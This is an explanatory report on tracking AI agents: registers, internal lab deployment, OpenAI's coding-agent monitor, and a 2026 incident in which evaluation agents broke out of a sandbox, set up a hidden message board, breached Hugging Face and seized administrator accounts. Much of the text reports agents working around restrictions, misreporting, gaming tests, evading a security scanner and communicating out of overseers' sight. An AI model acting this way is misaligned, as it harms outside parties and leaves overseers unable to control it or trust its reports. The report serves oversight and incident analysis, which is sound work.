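Before a workload runs, the software that launches it should make the first entry in the register, recording the checkpoint, the purpose, the expected number of agents, the machines, the outside systems the agents can reach and how to stop them. It should then give the workload its own credential. If the model servers reject requests without such a credential, the registration requirement becomes hard to evade.

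Each entry needs an expiry date and an owner, preferably a named person with a team as backup, since people go on holiday and change jobs. The owner of a two-day evaluation can extend it, but if nobody does, the system stops the workload, even if everyone has forgotten about it. This is close to the time-out suggested in a 2023 OpenAI paper.

While the workload runs, the software that manages its container should regularly report, perhaps every five minutes, that the workload is still running and how many instances it has. An agent responsible for its own reports could fail to send them or send false ones. If the reports stop, someone checks whether the workload has ended or only the reporting has failed. METR's investigators could not tell which had happened from OpenAI's July records.

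Staff then compare the register with records that other systems produce. Suppose an invented developer's register lists 200 live workloads containing about 6,000 instances, and the scheduler shows 203 running jobs. Matching them one by one gives this result:

| | Register | Scheduler |
|---|---|---|
| Same job number in both | 194 | 194 |
| Restarted after a crash under a new number | 4 | 4 |
| Finished, but still listed as live | 2 | 0 |
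| Data-processing jobs that run no model | 0 | 3 |
| Running, but never registered | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 200 | 203 |

Without the three data-processing jobs, both totals are 200, because the two stale entries cancel out the two missing ones. Anyone who compared only the totals would conclude that the register was complete. One missing job is a single instance of an old checkpoint that somebody left running to answer test questions. The other is an evaluation with six agents, which a researcher started from an old script that skips registration.

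The staff correct the register, which again has 200 live entries. Because the scheduler only covers the company's own cluster, they then check credentials. In the past hour, the model servers received requests under 199 credentials, 197 of which belong to live workloads. The other three live workloads sent no requests. Of the remaining two credentials, one belongs to a workload that ended 20 minutes ago. The other belongs to a workload that the register lists as closed three weeks ago, and the staff use the network log to trace its requests to a rented machine where four agents are still working.

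That makes 11 missing instances, but a copy of the weights running on rented chips might never contact the company's model servers. The cloud provider's bill offers a further check. It shows 2,304 chip-hours for the previous day, while registered workloads account for 2,112. The difference is

2,304 − 2,112 = 192 = 8 × 24,

so eight chips ran all day without an entry. They may belong to an idle machine that somebody forgot to return, or they may be running a model. Somebody has to go and look.

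The register listed more than 99.8% of instances, not counting any on those eight chips. But the missing instances were not a random sample, because they came from old scripts and forgotten accounts, which are also the places most likely to lack the company's current monitors and safeguards. The comparison should also use start and end times over the whole day, since a list of what is running at noon will miss an agent that ran from 10:00 to 10:05.

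### What companies and governments had adopted by late 2026

Companies that use agents have apparently found even larger gaps, although most of the evidence comes from firms that sell the remedy. *Most security teams don't know how many AI agents they're running* (Columbus, 2026) reports a claim by the security company CrowdStrike that its software found 18,000 agents on the machines of one large customer, which had approved 300. Infosecurity Magazine's *Shadow AI to Accountable Agents*, sponsored by the security firm RSA, describes a bank that believed it had no agents but had more than 4,000. It also cites a Cloud Security Alliance survey in which 82% of organisations had unknown agents. The articles name neither the customer nor the bank. The numbers also depend heavily on what counts as one agent, because a firm may approve a coding tool once and have thousands of employees who run it.

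Large software firms now sell registers of AI agents. Oracle announced one in autumn 2026 that records each agent's owner, version, permissions, status and the other software it depends on. Customers can also register agents built elsewhere, such as with Salesforce's tools, but an Oracle executive acknowledged that these would be overseen differently from agents on Oracle's own platform. Goldstuck reports in *Oracle AI World* that the part of the product meant to govern agents' behaviour was still in development.

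Other products look for agents that nobody registered. AiSeek's *AWS Opens a Gated Preview of Continuum for Agents Across Four Regions* (2026) reports that Amazon's cloud business began a limited preview on December 1 of a service that lists agents across its own, Microsoft's and Google's clouds without asking the agents' owners to register them. If it works, it would give customers an independent list to compare with their registers. According to Help Net Security's *AppViewX targets shadow AI risks with agent discovery and runtime enforcement* (2026), AppViewX, which sells digital identities for agents, says that its combination of detection methods misses no unapproved agents. Customers would struggle to check this, because any agent the software missed would not appear in its results.

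Identifiers for agents to use with outsiders are at an earlier stage. The identity-checking company Socure has announced a credential that ties an agent to a verified person or business. Any website can check the credential, which uses a format from the World Wide Web Consortium, a standards body. Socure plans a general release in early 2027. Help Net Security's *Socure links AI agents to verified people and businesses* (2026) reports that Socure can also recognise some well-known consumer agents with 99.99% accuracy, but this is the company's own figure from controlled tests and a poor guide to how well the product would recognise an agent designed to look human.

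Singapore is exploring whether the internet's domain name system, which connects web addresses to machines, could also show who controls an agent. Google, Cloudflare, GoDaddy and Infoblox demonstrated a version of this with the country's media and technology regulator in October 2026. Biometric Update's *Singapore explores internet domain system to identify and track AI agents* reports that a member of parliament, Tin Pei Ling, proposed a national registry that would link agents to responsible organisations and list what they may do. The government was still considering the idea. It planned to build on international standards, which a minister called "emerging", and to add its own where industry left gaps.

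Developers publish little that would help outsiders recognise or assess their agents. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), the second edition of a survey by academic researchers, examined 30 widely used agents and found no public information for 135 of 240 safety-related entries, or 56%. Only four of the agents had formal safety and evaluation documents of their own, according to the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*. Particle.news' *MIT Index Finds AI Agents Proliferating With High Autonomy* reports that 21 did not disclose that they were automated, and that only seven had published a stable identifying text or range of network addresses that websites could use to recognise them.

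The Index relies on public information, so a developer with an excellent private register would get no credit for it. The researchers gave companies four weeks to correct their entries, but the AI Agent Index's *Further Details* reports a response rate of 23%, and companies made substantive comments on only four of the 30 agents. Some blanks may therefore be there because companies weren't interested in answering, rather than because they had done no safety work. Either way, a website trying to identify a visiting agent still lacks that information.

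### Privacy, cost and evasion

An agent's ID can threaten privacy even if it contains no name. A personal assistant that shows the same ID everywhere lets others track its owner's interests, much as a browser cookie does, and a government could force the deployer to reveal the owner. Chan and colleagues propose that anyone who consults the records should get only the minimum needed for a legitimate purpose, which could mean summary statistics instead of individual records. Regulators may sometimes need records that identify a user, and access to those could require a compelling reason, approval from an independent party, or both. The newsletter AI Frontiers describes a design in which agents carry pseudonyms. Like a licence plate, a pseudonym reveals little by itself, but a registry links it to a responsible person who can be identified when someone has grounds to ask.

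That protects people from shops and advertisers, but it requires them to trust the registry, which would hold a list that hackers and governments would want. The privacy objection is much weaker for a developer's own evaluations and training runs, because the agents there mostly work on test problems and the company already owns the records.

A register is cheap because each workload needs only a short entry. Logs take more space, but a large developer can probably afford to store them. At an assumed price of $20 per terabyte per month, the 50 petabytes that OpenAI was searching in autumn 2026 would cost about $1 million a month to keep. Examining logs costs more. OpenAI researchers calculated in 2023 that using the same model to check everything an agent writes could double the computing bill, and they expected competition to push companies towards less monitoring. A smaller model is cheaper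 but may miss things. The researchers also thought monitoring might cost less than this because recognising bad behaviour may be easier than producing good work.

IDs might also strengthen the largest AI companies. If banks and shops accept only agents from a few approved deployers, people who run their own models will have to switch to one of those deployers or stop using agents at those businesses. The ID paper suggests a free, automatic service for issuing IDs, modelled on Let's Encrypt, which gives websites free security certificates. Independent users could then get IDs, but criminals could also get them easily unless the service checked who was applying.

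The hardest objection to answer is that people with bad intentions won't register. They can download an open-weight model, run it on their own hardware and have it imitate a person. Chan and colleagues accept that IDs cannot fully prevent misuse, and warn that a stolen ID could lead to accusations against an innocent user. To counter evasion, they propose checks where agents need something from others. A bank can ask for an ID before a large transfer, and a cloud company can question customers who rent enough chips to run thousands of agents. For agents on private hardware, Chan and colleagues suggest relying on reports from those who encounter them.

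These checks would make some crimes harder, but they do little for the owner of a server that an agent breaks into, because the agent wouldn't identify itself. OpenAI's 2023 paper acknowledges this. Registration is more likely to work inside a developer, where many workloads go unregistered through carelessness. The researcher with the old script in the example wasn't hiding anything. An agent that started copies of itself without permission would have no reason to register them. The developer would then depend on the scheduler, the bill and the network log, which would help only if the agent couldn't alter them too.

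## Agents inside the laboratories, 2025 to mid-2026

A developer controls the machines its staff use, so it could record everything its agents do there. In 2025, outside researchers began to warn that developers seemed to make little use of this ability. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) set out the argument at length in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, written for Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour.

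### The warning of 2025

Apollo examined internal deployment. AI companies have their most capable models before anyone else can use them. OpenAI, for example, had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it. Apollo expected companies to keep more of their best models to themselves. Researchers are an AI company's scarcest and most expensive workers, so a model that can do part of their work may be worth more to the company if it uses the model internally than if it sells access. Secrecy also keeps competitors from learning what the model can do.

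Apollo thought that safeguards would probably be weaker on models used inside the laboratories. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests can make it less useful, and a company has less reason to accept that when its reputation with customers isn't at stake. Researchers also work with "helpful-only" models, which comply with any request. An internal agent might also have access that no customer's agent would get, including to the company's code, its computing cluster and the software that supervises the agent. Companies could therefore do the least testing on the models with the most ability and access.

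One of Apollo's main fears was that a model with hidden goals of its own would help build its successor. Apollo looked at how other industries handle dangerous products before sale. In the United States, a pesticide maker needs a permit from the Environmental Protection Agency to test an unregistered product. Apollo found no comparable system for the internal use of AI.

Apollo recommended that before staff start using a model, companies test it for hidden goals and check whether their controls would hold against it. Each model would have a written policy on which employees and which other AI systems may use it, and for what. An internal team would run the tests and enforce the restrictions. A separate board, preferably of outside experts, would decide whether staff could use the model, and could review its use daily. The board would have dashboards, alerts for unusual access and logs detailed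 enough to reconstruct events. Apollo also wanted companies to share information about these models with selected government agencies and plan jointly for emergencies.

Apollo based much of its argument on companies' incentives and acknowledged how little it knew about what they did in private. It cited Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, as saying that companies apparently did not monitor internal use. In *AI companies' unmonitored internal AI use poses serious risks*, Adler (2025) reviewed companies' public documents and advised readers to assume that a company couldn't see all its internal use unless it said otherwise. At a minimum, he wanted companies to log all internal use and search the logs later for signs of deception. The lack of any mention of monitoring in public documents is weak evidence that a company did none, but OpenAI's monitor for internal coding agents, the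 best documented of the period, seems to have started only in late 2025, some months after Adler and Apollo wrote.

### Why staff use is hard to follow

Customers build software around a particular version of a model and complain when it changes, so developers release distinct versions and keep them fairly stable. Kwon and Casper (2026) point out in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that nothing similar slows change inside a company. Staff can retrain a model, connect it to other systems or split it into several variants without a release date to trigger testing. Apollo noted that some companies seemed to let employees make their own variants, which colleagues might then reuse unchecked. An inventory that lists only "the new model" would miss most of these changes and variants.

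Many people can also start a run, as can some of the models. Kwon and Casper describe internal systems that call other AI systems, change the code those systems depend on and launch training runs. Suppose one agent starts a second, which edits a program that a third uses the next day. Separate records of the agents would not show that the first had affected the third. According to Kwon and Casper, no single check, such as a filter on requests or a periodic audit, can capture the combined risk.

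The safeguards that companies built for customers mainly guard against strangers with bad intentions. Kwon and Casper think companies are willing to accept weaker safeguards internally in return for better performance, because they know who their internal users are and control their working environment. This is a sensible approach to human misuse, since employees have contracts and reputations to lose, but it does little to stop an agent from doing something its user never asked for.

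Longer tasks make agents harder to track. Someone who asks an agent for a ten-minute repair may look at what it did, but few people will read three days of commands. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, cites METR's finding that Claude Mythos Preview could handle tasks of "at least" 16 hours, near the limit of what METR could measure. The 16 hours is the time a skilled person would need, so the agent may finish sooner, but agents that keep trying after repeated failures can also run for much longer.

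### How many agents were running

On September 17, 2026, Anthropic published one of the few counts of agents inside a laboratory. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work at any one time in August on the company's most-used internal platform. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* gives the number as "over 30,000". The company-wide total was presumably higher, because the company also used other platforms.

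The number of agents that start each day depends on how long they run. If the number running is steady, then

agents started per hour = agents running ÷ average running time in hours.

If 30,000 agents were running at any one time and each ran for an hour on average, 720,000 would start every day, and an inventory that was accurate at noon would be mostly out of date by two o'clock. If they ran for a day on average, 30,000 would start every day. Anthropic also counted more than a billion agent decisions in August, or roughly 370 per second. If a person needed ten seconds to read each one, keeping up would take about 3,700 people reading at all times.

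No comparable figure seems to exist for 2025, but the growth must have been fast. The Decoder reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code going into Anthropic's products in 2026, compared with a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. Anthropic estimated that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Claude leads a task when it does most of the work from a general instruction while a person supervises. A supervisor who gives only general instructions probably knows less about the individual steps than one who specifies them.

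### OpenAI's monitor for coding agents

By spring 2026, OpenAI was using GPT-5.4 Thinking to monitor the coding agents its employees used every day, according to the company's account as summarised in *OpenAI Uses GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents, Revealing Misalignment Risks* (Shapiro, 2026). The model read the complete record of each session, including the user's messages, the agent's chain of thought, and the agent's commands and their results. It then assessed whether the agent had done what the user intended and followed the company's security rules.

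The monitor rated each session for severity within 30 minutes after it ended and alerted OpenAI's safety and security teams to possible problems. In about five months, it reviewed tens of millions of trajectories (the full sequences of an agent's actions). About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts, many because staff were deliberately testing the system, and none reached the highest severity level.

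OpenAI sorted what it was looking for by how often it occurred:

| Frequency | Behaviour |
|---|---|
| Common, but under 1% of traffic | Working around restrictions, misreporting what the agent had done, hiding doubts from the user |
| Uncommon | Asking for needless confirmations, gaming a test instead of fixing the problem |
| Rare, with severe consequences | Sending data to unapproved outside services, deleting data or stopping programs without permission |
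| Very rare | Obeying instructions hidden in data, trying to manipulate a monitor or grader |
| Seen only in artificial tests | Deliberately underperforming, sabotage, scheming |

If 1% of 20 million sessions involved misbehaviour, that would be 200,000 sessions, far more than the 1,000 or so that led to moderate alerts, so most of the misbehaviour was probably minor. OpenAI found that its models were sometimes too eager to get around restrictions to finish a task, but it saw no sign of goals beyond the task. In one case, it discovered that its own instructions had encouraged an agent to look for workarounds. Rewriting them reduced the behaviour but did not eliminate it.

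The monitor also covered sessions that people probably would not have looked at. In one, an employee had set up a loop that repeatedly prompted a model for the time. The model worked out that it was talking to a program and began sending it instructions, some of them destructive. OpenAI attributed this more to confusion than to an attempt at manipulation.

According to OpenAI, the monitor flagged every problem that employees reported independently, as well as others that people would probably have missed. This is good evidence that it caught obvious cases, but employees only report what they notice, and OpenAI could not say how often both they and the monitor missed something. The monitor achieved a perfect score in a test where an agent tried to sabotage code, but OpenAI considered the test unrealistically easy. OpenAI also planned to test whether a monitor might cooperate with the agent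 it was supposed to watch, which is a worry when both are similar models.

The review came after the work was done, so it could not prevent harmful actions. A 30-minute delay is short for a ten-minute task, but if the monitor waits until the end of a 72-hour task, a harmful action in the first hour could go unreported for another 71.5 hours. OpenAI planned to move towards checking actions before they happened.

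The monitor did not cover less than 0.1% of traffic, mostly from custom setups and agents running on employees' own machines. Of 20 million sessions, that would be up to 20,000. The percentage also applied only to coding agents, and the monitor covered what OpenAI called "standard" internal deployments of them. A reader in the spring could easily have thought the figure meant that OpenAI was monitoring almost everything.

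### The model that kept trying

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 20, 2026) describes how the company had to withdraw a model from its own staff. The model could work by itself for very long periods and had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. OpenAI had given a limited group of employees access and was monitoring their use, but the model behaved in ways that earlier tests had not revealed.

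One incident happened during an internal OpenAI evaluation based on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. The model being evaluated found a considerable improvement. OpenAI had told it to post its results only to Slack, which the company uses for messaging, but contest participants were supposed to submit theirs on GitHub, a public code-sharing website. The model followed the contest's instructions. Its sandbox was supposed to block outside websites, but after about an hour the model found a weakness in the sandbox and posted the result publicly.

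OpenAI could stop the agent and quickly closed its submission, but it could not undo the disclosure because other participants had already seen the submission. Six successive record-breaking entries cited it, including one by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, which another company was testing on the same contest. The disclosure seems to have done no harm beyond giving away a research result.

After this and similar incidents, OpenAI paused internal use of the model. It wrote new tests based on the failures and trained the model to remember its instructions better during long tasks. It also built a monitor that follows the whole sequence of actions while the agent works. The monitor can pause a session and alert the user, who decides whether the agent should continue.

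OpenAI then replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, though OpenAI gives no numbers. It judged the missed actions to be of low severity. In one of them, the model tried to end every program it had permission to stop on its machine, and failed only because the command timed out. The results are encouraging, but the test used failures OpenAI already knew about, so it is weaker evidence about new ones.

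OpenAI restored limited access several weeks before July 20 and wrote in the post that it had seen no serious circumvention of safeguards since then. On the day it published the post, it discovered that its models had probably broken into Hugging Face during an evaluation. OpenAI doesn't give exact dates for the earlier incidents or the pause, so we can't calculate how long detection took.

### Harmless steps, harmful sequences

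Many safety controls examine one action at a time and either allow it, block it or ask a person. They work badly when the harm depends on a combination of actions. For example, an agent repairing a sales report might copy a table of customer records into a test folder in the morning to reproduce an error. In the afternoon, it might make the folder public so that an outside designer can see the new charts. A monitor that checks each action separately might approve both, because staff often copy data for testing and test folders usually contain made-up data. Only someone who remembered the morning's action would see that the agent had published the customer records.

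A persistent agent may also learn what a control misses. In another case in OpenAI's post, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem it had been given. A security scanner blocked its first attempt, so it looked for a way around the scanner. It said so openly in its comments to the user and in its chain of thought, but a check on individual commands would not have used that evidence.

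Following the whole sequence costs more. If a monitor rereads the entire record after each of n actions, the number of actions it reads is

1 + 2 + … + n = n(n + 1)/2.

Over 1,000 actions, a monitor that rereads the full history after each one has to process 500,500 actions, compared with 1,000 for a monitor that reads each action once. Checking after every 50 actions reduces the number to 10,500, but the agent can take up to 49 more actions after a harmful one before the next check. Developers can avoid some of the computation by reusing earlier results or summarising old material, although a summary may leave out the detail that matters.

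Long runs also produce more false alarms. If a monitor wrongly pauses an agent once in every 1,000 checks, an agent that goes through 2,000 independent checks has a chance of

1 − 0.999²⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.86,

or 86%, of at least one needless interruption. OpenAI made the first version of its new monitor deliberately cautious and has since adjusted it to interrupt less.

### Training runs and evaluations

OpenAI later said that it had monitored agents in training runs and evaluations much less than the coding agents its staff used, although the training and evaluation agents also ran on the company's machines and often used its newest models.

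There were understandable reasons to monitor coding agents first. They worked with real company systems and could read the documentation of their own safeguards, whereas an evaluation agent usually had an artificial task in a sandbox. Monitoring training would also have been expensive, because a model may attempt a problem many times. Software scores the results, and no one needs to read most of the attempts. In hacking evaluations, the agent was supposed to attack something, so a monitor looking for attacks would raise constant alarms unless it could tell the test's target from a real company's server.

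The best reason was experience with earlier models. According to OpenAI, when those models ran into the limits of a sandbox, they "would simply stop and return to the user." In the NanoGPT contest, the models gave up on the GitHub submission. If agents give up at a barrier, a sandbox with an undiscovered weakness works almost as well as a perfect one, and reading every transcript seems unnecessary.

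That experience was a poor guide to how a model trained to keep trying would behave. The NanoGPT incident had given OpenAI a warning, because it happened during an evaluation, the kind of workload the company was monitoring least. The monitor OpenAI built in response relied on a user to review a paused session and decide what to do. An evaluation with thousands of agents doesn't have a user to review each one, and the person who started it may be asleep.

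## OpenAI's agents and the Hugging Face breach: what the company knew and when

The breach of Hugging Face in July 2026 came from an evaluation of this kind. OpenAI's technical report on the case ends with a list of events timed to the minute in UTC, so readers can compare when something happened with when someone at the company understood it. OpenAI compiled the list afterwards, so an entry for May means only that a record from May existed, and often nobody had looked at that record at the time.

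### Signs from April to June

The first entry is for April 20, when agents wrote a file to OpenAI's internal store of software packages. OpenAI had set up the store so that agents could download programs, and did not expect them to upload anything. The file seems to have done no harm, and OpenAI does not mention anyone noticing it that spring.

On May 12, an agent in a training run needed a file that was missing from its task, so it left a note in the store asking other agents to upload it. OpenAI had meant these agents to work separately, but others soon found such notes and added their own. The store became what OpenAI calls a message board. The agents could post with the credential OpenAI had given them for downloading software, so posting required no break-in that a security tool might have detected.

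On May 26, agents in training reached the internet without permission. Around the same time, an internal team saw several cases of forbidden internet access and an agent using the message board. OpenAI does not name the team or say whom it told. So by the end of May, someone at the company had seen both behaviours that led to the July breach.

The Straits Times' *OpenAI's rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses* reports that Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, an independent researcher in Germany, found traces of the agents' activity in September. He said the agents took over two Hugging Face user accounts and sent oddly formatted files to Hugging Face's servers as early as May 13. Researchers who reviewed the traces thought the agents might have been testing the site for weaknesses, but saw no sign that they got in. OpenAI replied that it had already disclosed the May 13 event. Its August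 report does describe an agent that used someone's exposed access token that day to look for a file, but the researchers said the probing went further.

On the evening of June 26, agents in an ExploitGym run gained administrator control of the package store. An alert followed on June 27 because something was scanning OpenAI's research network. The responders traced the scanning to ExploitGym and found that the agents were using the store to exchange messages and to reach other parts of the network, but the on-call staff let the run continue. OpenAI doesn't give their reasons, but they may have expected hacking because ExploitGym is a test of it. They apparently did not discover that the agents had been administrators of the store since the previous evening.

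### The outage and the restart

Late on July 4, the agents' traffic overloaded the package store and it stopped working. While restoring it on July 5, responders found an unauthorised account and other signs that someone had taken administrator control. They took the store offline, cancelled the agents' credentials, and brought a rebuilt store into service early on July 6. OpenAI also told the software's maker about the flaw the agents had used.

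The repair of the security flaw was quick and fairly thorough. Rebuilding the store also erased the agents' message board, but only as a side effect. The leaders of the response did not realise that the board existed or why the agents' messages to each other mattered, although on-call responders had identified the board eight days earlier.

The hacking evaluations resumed on July 7. At 12:06 a.m. on July 8, an agent was on the public internet again, and by that afternoon the agents had a new message board.

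OpenAI had trained the main research model while the first board was in use. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that agents in training were sometimes rewarded after using methods OpenAI had not intended, which makes a model more likely to use them again. OpenAI later found that the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication, such as passing data to other agents, had risen sharply during one of the model's training runs. Erasing the notes on July 6 left these habits in the weights. If the late-May observation had reached the people responsible for training, they could have corrected the rewards as well as the network.

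### The breach and the link to OpenAI

Some ExploitGym tasks may be impossible, and agents stuck on them began looking for help on outside services. Between July 11 and 13, they ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI's list now has 25 entries for those three days, and apparently nobody at the company read any of the underlying records at the time.

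Hugging Face noticed the attack and published an account of it on July 16. Its security team had logged more than 17,000 attack events, according to The Record. On July 17, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether the attacker had taken any of OpenAI's data.

On July 19, at 12:03 UTC, OpenAI's security tool raised an alert about unusual use of accounts connected with the package store. Agents had turned to OpenAI's own systems after July 13, and the tool had detected this later activity rather than the Hugging Face breach itself. If the agents had stopped after Hugging Face, OpenAI might have taken much longer to learn of the breach.

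Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, five hours and 34 minutes after the alert. In the meantime, agents read 956 stored passwords, keys and other secrets, took over one of the machines the package store ran on and created another administrator account. The secrets included credentials belonging to the security tool that had raised the alert.

OpenAI linked its incident to the Hugging Face breach on July 20. Its responders had found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an outside account, and they contacted Hugging Face so that it could cancel them. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them while responding to the attack on its systems. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, says this exchange was when OpenAI realised that the two incidents were the same. Hugging Face had also found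 the address of OpenAI's package store and the same outside account during its investigation. Each company had part of the evidence, and they had to compare records to connect it. They had been in contact on July 17, but OpenAI was then asking as a possible victim.

### How long detection took

The answer depends on which act one starts from and on who has to know about it. The table gives the main intervals.

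| Act | Time of the act (UTC) | Who recognised it, and when | Detection lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| First file in the package store | April 20, 07:59 | Apparently the investigators, after July 19 | 90 days or more |
| First note on the message board | May 12, 17:06 | An internal team, around May 26 | About 2 weeks |
| The same note | May 12, 17:06 | On-call responders, who found the board on June 27 | About 46 days |
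| Administrator control of the store | June 26, 20:15 | Incident responders, July 5, about 19:50 | Just under 9 days |
| Internet access after the restart | July 8, 00:06 | Incident responders, after the alert of July 19, 12:03 | At least 11.5 days |
| First internal data from Hugging Face | July 11, 04:38 | Incident responders, July 20 | 8.8 to 9.8 days |

The last row has a range because OpenAI does not say what time on July 20 it made the link. That day began 8 days, 19 hours and 22 minutes after the first data left Hugging Face and ended 24 hours later.

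News reports often said that OpenAI took a week to notice, but they counted the week from different dates. *OpenAI's rogue agent went on a hacking spree that lasted days* (Moon, 2026) repeated Reuters' finding that the agent had been free for a week, which Reuters counted from an attempted escape around July 9. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) said that the company learned of the breach a week after it happened, which is correct if counted from the breach's last day, July 13. July 11 is a more useful starting point for deciding how fast a monitor has to be, because there was still something to prevent then.

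The intervals also didn't shrink over the summer, as they would have if each discovery had made the next one easier. In May, one team recognised the message board after about two weeks. In July, agents set up a new board and used it for 11 days before the alert that led to its discovery.

### Why the warnings stayed separate

Staff treated each warning as a separate fault. In June they saw a network scan and traced it to a known test. In July they saw a broken service and then a flaw in another company's software. These descriptions were accurate, and the July ones led to sensible repairs. But the repairs dealt only with the package store, where the behaviour had shown up. Agents willing to misuse one service were likely to look for another way once OpenAI fixed it.

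Different people also saw each warning. An internal team made the May observation, on-call responders handled the June alert, and the leaders of the July response did not grasp what either group had seen. OpenAI's remedies suggest that nobody was responsible for connecting the warnings, though the company doesn't say so outright. It is writing rules about which behaviours staff must escalate, which teams must take part in a response, and who can stop a run or approve its restart. It also observes that agents' misbehaviour does not always fit the usual categories of safety or security. A security responder who sees a test agent misusing a server may look for the server's vulnerability, while an alignment researcher (someone who studies whether models do what people intend) might ask why the agent tried to misuse it.

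OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that the company's chain-of-thought monitors, which automatically read agents' reasoning, "did not run on the evaluations in this incident." The monitors did cover many training runs of OpenAI's leading models, but the company does not specify whether these included the May and June runs in which the message board first appeared. If they did, either the monitors missed the behaviour or people did not act on their findings, and running the same monitors on more workloads would not be enough to fix the problem.

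A reader would have found plenty to see. The agents wrote openly about what they were doing, including that it might be unauthorised. OpenAI also had a good clue about where to look first. None of its models had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, or 22%, and this group supplied 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the July message board. If D is the number of tasks they discussed, the share of unsolved tasks that came up was 0.93D/198, and the share of the others was 0.07D/700. The ratio is

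(0.93 / 198) ÷ (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47,

so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up. OpenAI could have listed the unsolved tasks before the run, because the list depends only on earlier results. A monitor with a small budget could have started there, although agents on hard tasks work longer and those 22% of tasks would have produced more than 22% of the text.

OpenAI wrote that some early signals it missed "could have triggered an earlier response" in its technical report, and that they "should have" in a shorter post published the same day.

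### Counting the agents afterwards

The best-known figures in the case come from METR's August 26 report, written with Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. According to the report, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

OpenAI gave the investigators the contents of the storage area that had served as the main message board, about 20 million entries. Roughly 1.2 million of these began with two letters that the agents used to mark their messages. Most of the marked entries were fragments, because agents cut a file into hundreds or thousands of pieces to post it. The reassembled pieces made about 6,000 files. The investigators also identified about 63,000 single messages, and thought the unsorted remainder probably contained a few hundred more files and a few thousand more messages, which would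 bring the total above 70,000. Counting every marked entry as a separate communication would have overstated the total by a factor of about 17.

To identify the agents, OpenAI searched its transcripts from July 7 to 13 for mentions of marked entries in this storage area. The search found 1,196 transcripts, 1,074 from the research model and 122 from GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI has since released to the public. The investigators then traced messages to the agents that wrote and read them. To check that the collection was complete, they picked 100 messages at random and looked for the action that had produced each one. They concluded that the agents in their collection accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board.

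Even if only 20,000 agents were running at the time, the 1,200 on the board would be 6% of them, and those in the attack would be 3.5%. Some agents that found the board declined to join the hacking, and a few argued against it, so the 1,200 may include agents that read the messages and left.

The counts cover only the period OpenAI set for the review, June 26 to July 13, and nearly all the transcripts are from July 7 or later. They leave out the message boards of May and most of June, and the agents that attacked OpenAI's own systems up to July 19. The review also did not cover OpenAI's safeguards or the quality of its own investigation. METR therefore cannot settle whether the company should have noticed sooner.

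The investigators had no direct access to OpenAI's systems, so they had to request data. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published report, but METR states that nothing important to its conclusions is missing, except where it says otherwise. By the time OpenAI copied the message board on July 20, agents had taken over the machines that held it. METR thinks the agents are unlikely to have altered the messages in any important way, but can't rule it out.

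The AI agents that did most of the investigators' reading ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the incident. METR noticed that they tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about. It found no case of lying but was not confident that it would have detected one. METR took no payment, but it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. It acknowledges that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future influenced some of its decisions about wording and redactions, but it stands by its conclusions. The figures are probably roughly right, but nobody outside OpenAI can repeat the counts.

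### Finding everything that had to be stopped

Once OpenAI knew that its models were responsible, it had to find every place where they were running. Responders started with the ExploitGym evaluation, and by July 20 they had stopped its active runs and blocked anyone at the company from starting new ones. But the models could also be running in other tests, in training or in an employee's experiment. Those jobs would not have ExploitGym in their names, so responders also had to search by model.

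By July 23, responders had reports that every workload using the family of research models was shut down, and OpenAI had locked the weights. Two days later, OpenAI stopped all training and use of the main research model and of other models derived from it. If the July 23 reports were complete, it is unclear what was left to stop. The reports may have covered a narrower group of jobs, or the later step may have been a general ban, but OpenAI doesn't explain. On July 29, responders found a low-traffic checkpoint still running, which shows that the reports were incomplete and that the company had wrongly believed for six days that the whole family was off.

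OpenAI does not describe how it found the checkpoint or why it had missed it. If responders had asked each team to stop its own jobs, they would have learned only about the jobs people remembered. They would also have had trouble using traffic to spot a little-used checkpoint among busier models. A more reliable method is to list every saved checkpoint in the family and check which ones are loaded on any server. This requires a complete list of checkpoints and their copies, and OpenAI was still removing copies from their original research locations as part of the clean-up.

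There is no indication that the leftover checkpoint did anything harmful. But responders could not have known that in advance, and events on July 19 had shown how long the effects of an earlier run could last. That day, agents from a different unreleased model came across key material that earlier agents had left in the package store and used it to regain administrator control, which they could do whether or not the earlier agents were still running.

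So the responders also needed an inventory of what the agents had made. In the first hours of July 20, they shut down six groups of containers that the models had created, disabled 311 sections of the package store that agents had used for messages, and removed the 22 administrator accounts. They wiped and reinstalled the machines known to be compromised and began rebuilding the whole cluster, including its database and storage. Agents had also opened public entry points that may have exposed part of the research environment to the internet. OpenAI added controls to prevent new ones.

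The agents had stored some files and credentials in an account belonging to a user of an outside service that OpenAI has not named. Responders had to preserve these files as evidence before removing them, and among them they found the credentials that led to Hugging Face. If they had deleted everything at once, OpenAI might have missed the link. In an update to its first public statement, OpenAI (2026) reported that its models had used four accounts on four services in the incident, and a few more in other evaluations. By then it was also searching through older runs, which it continued to do into the autumn.

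### Criticism and OpenAI's replies

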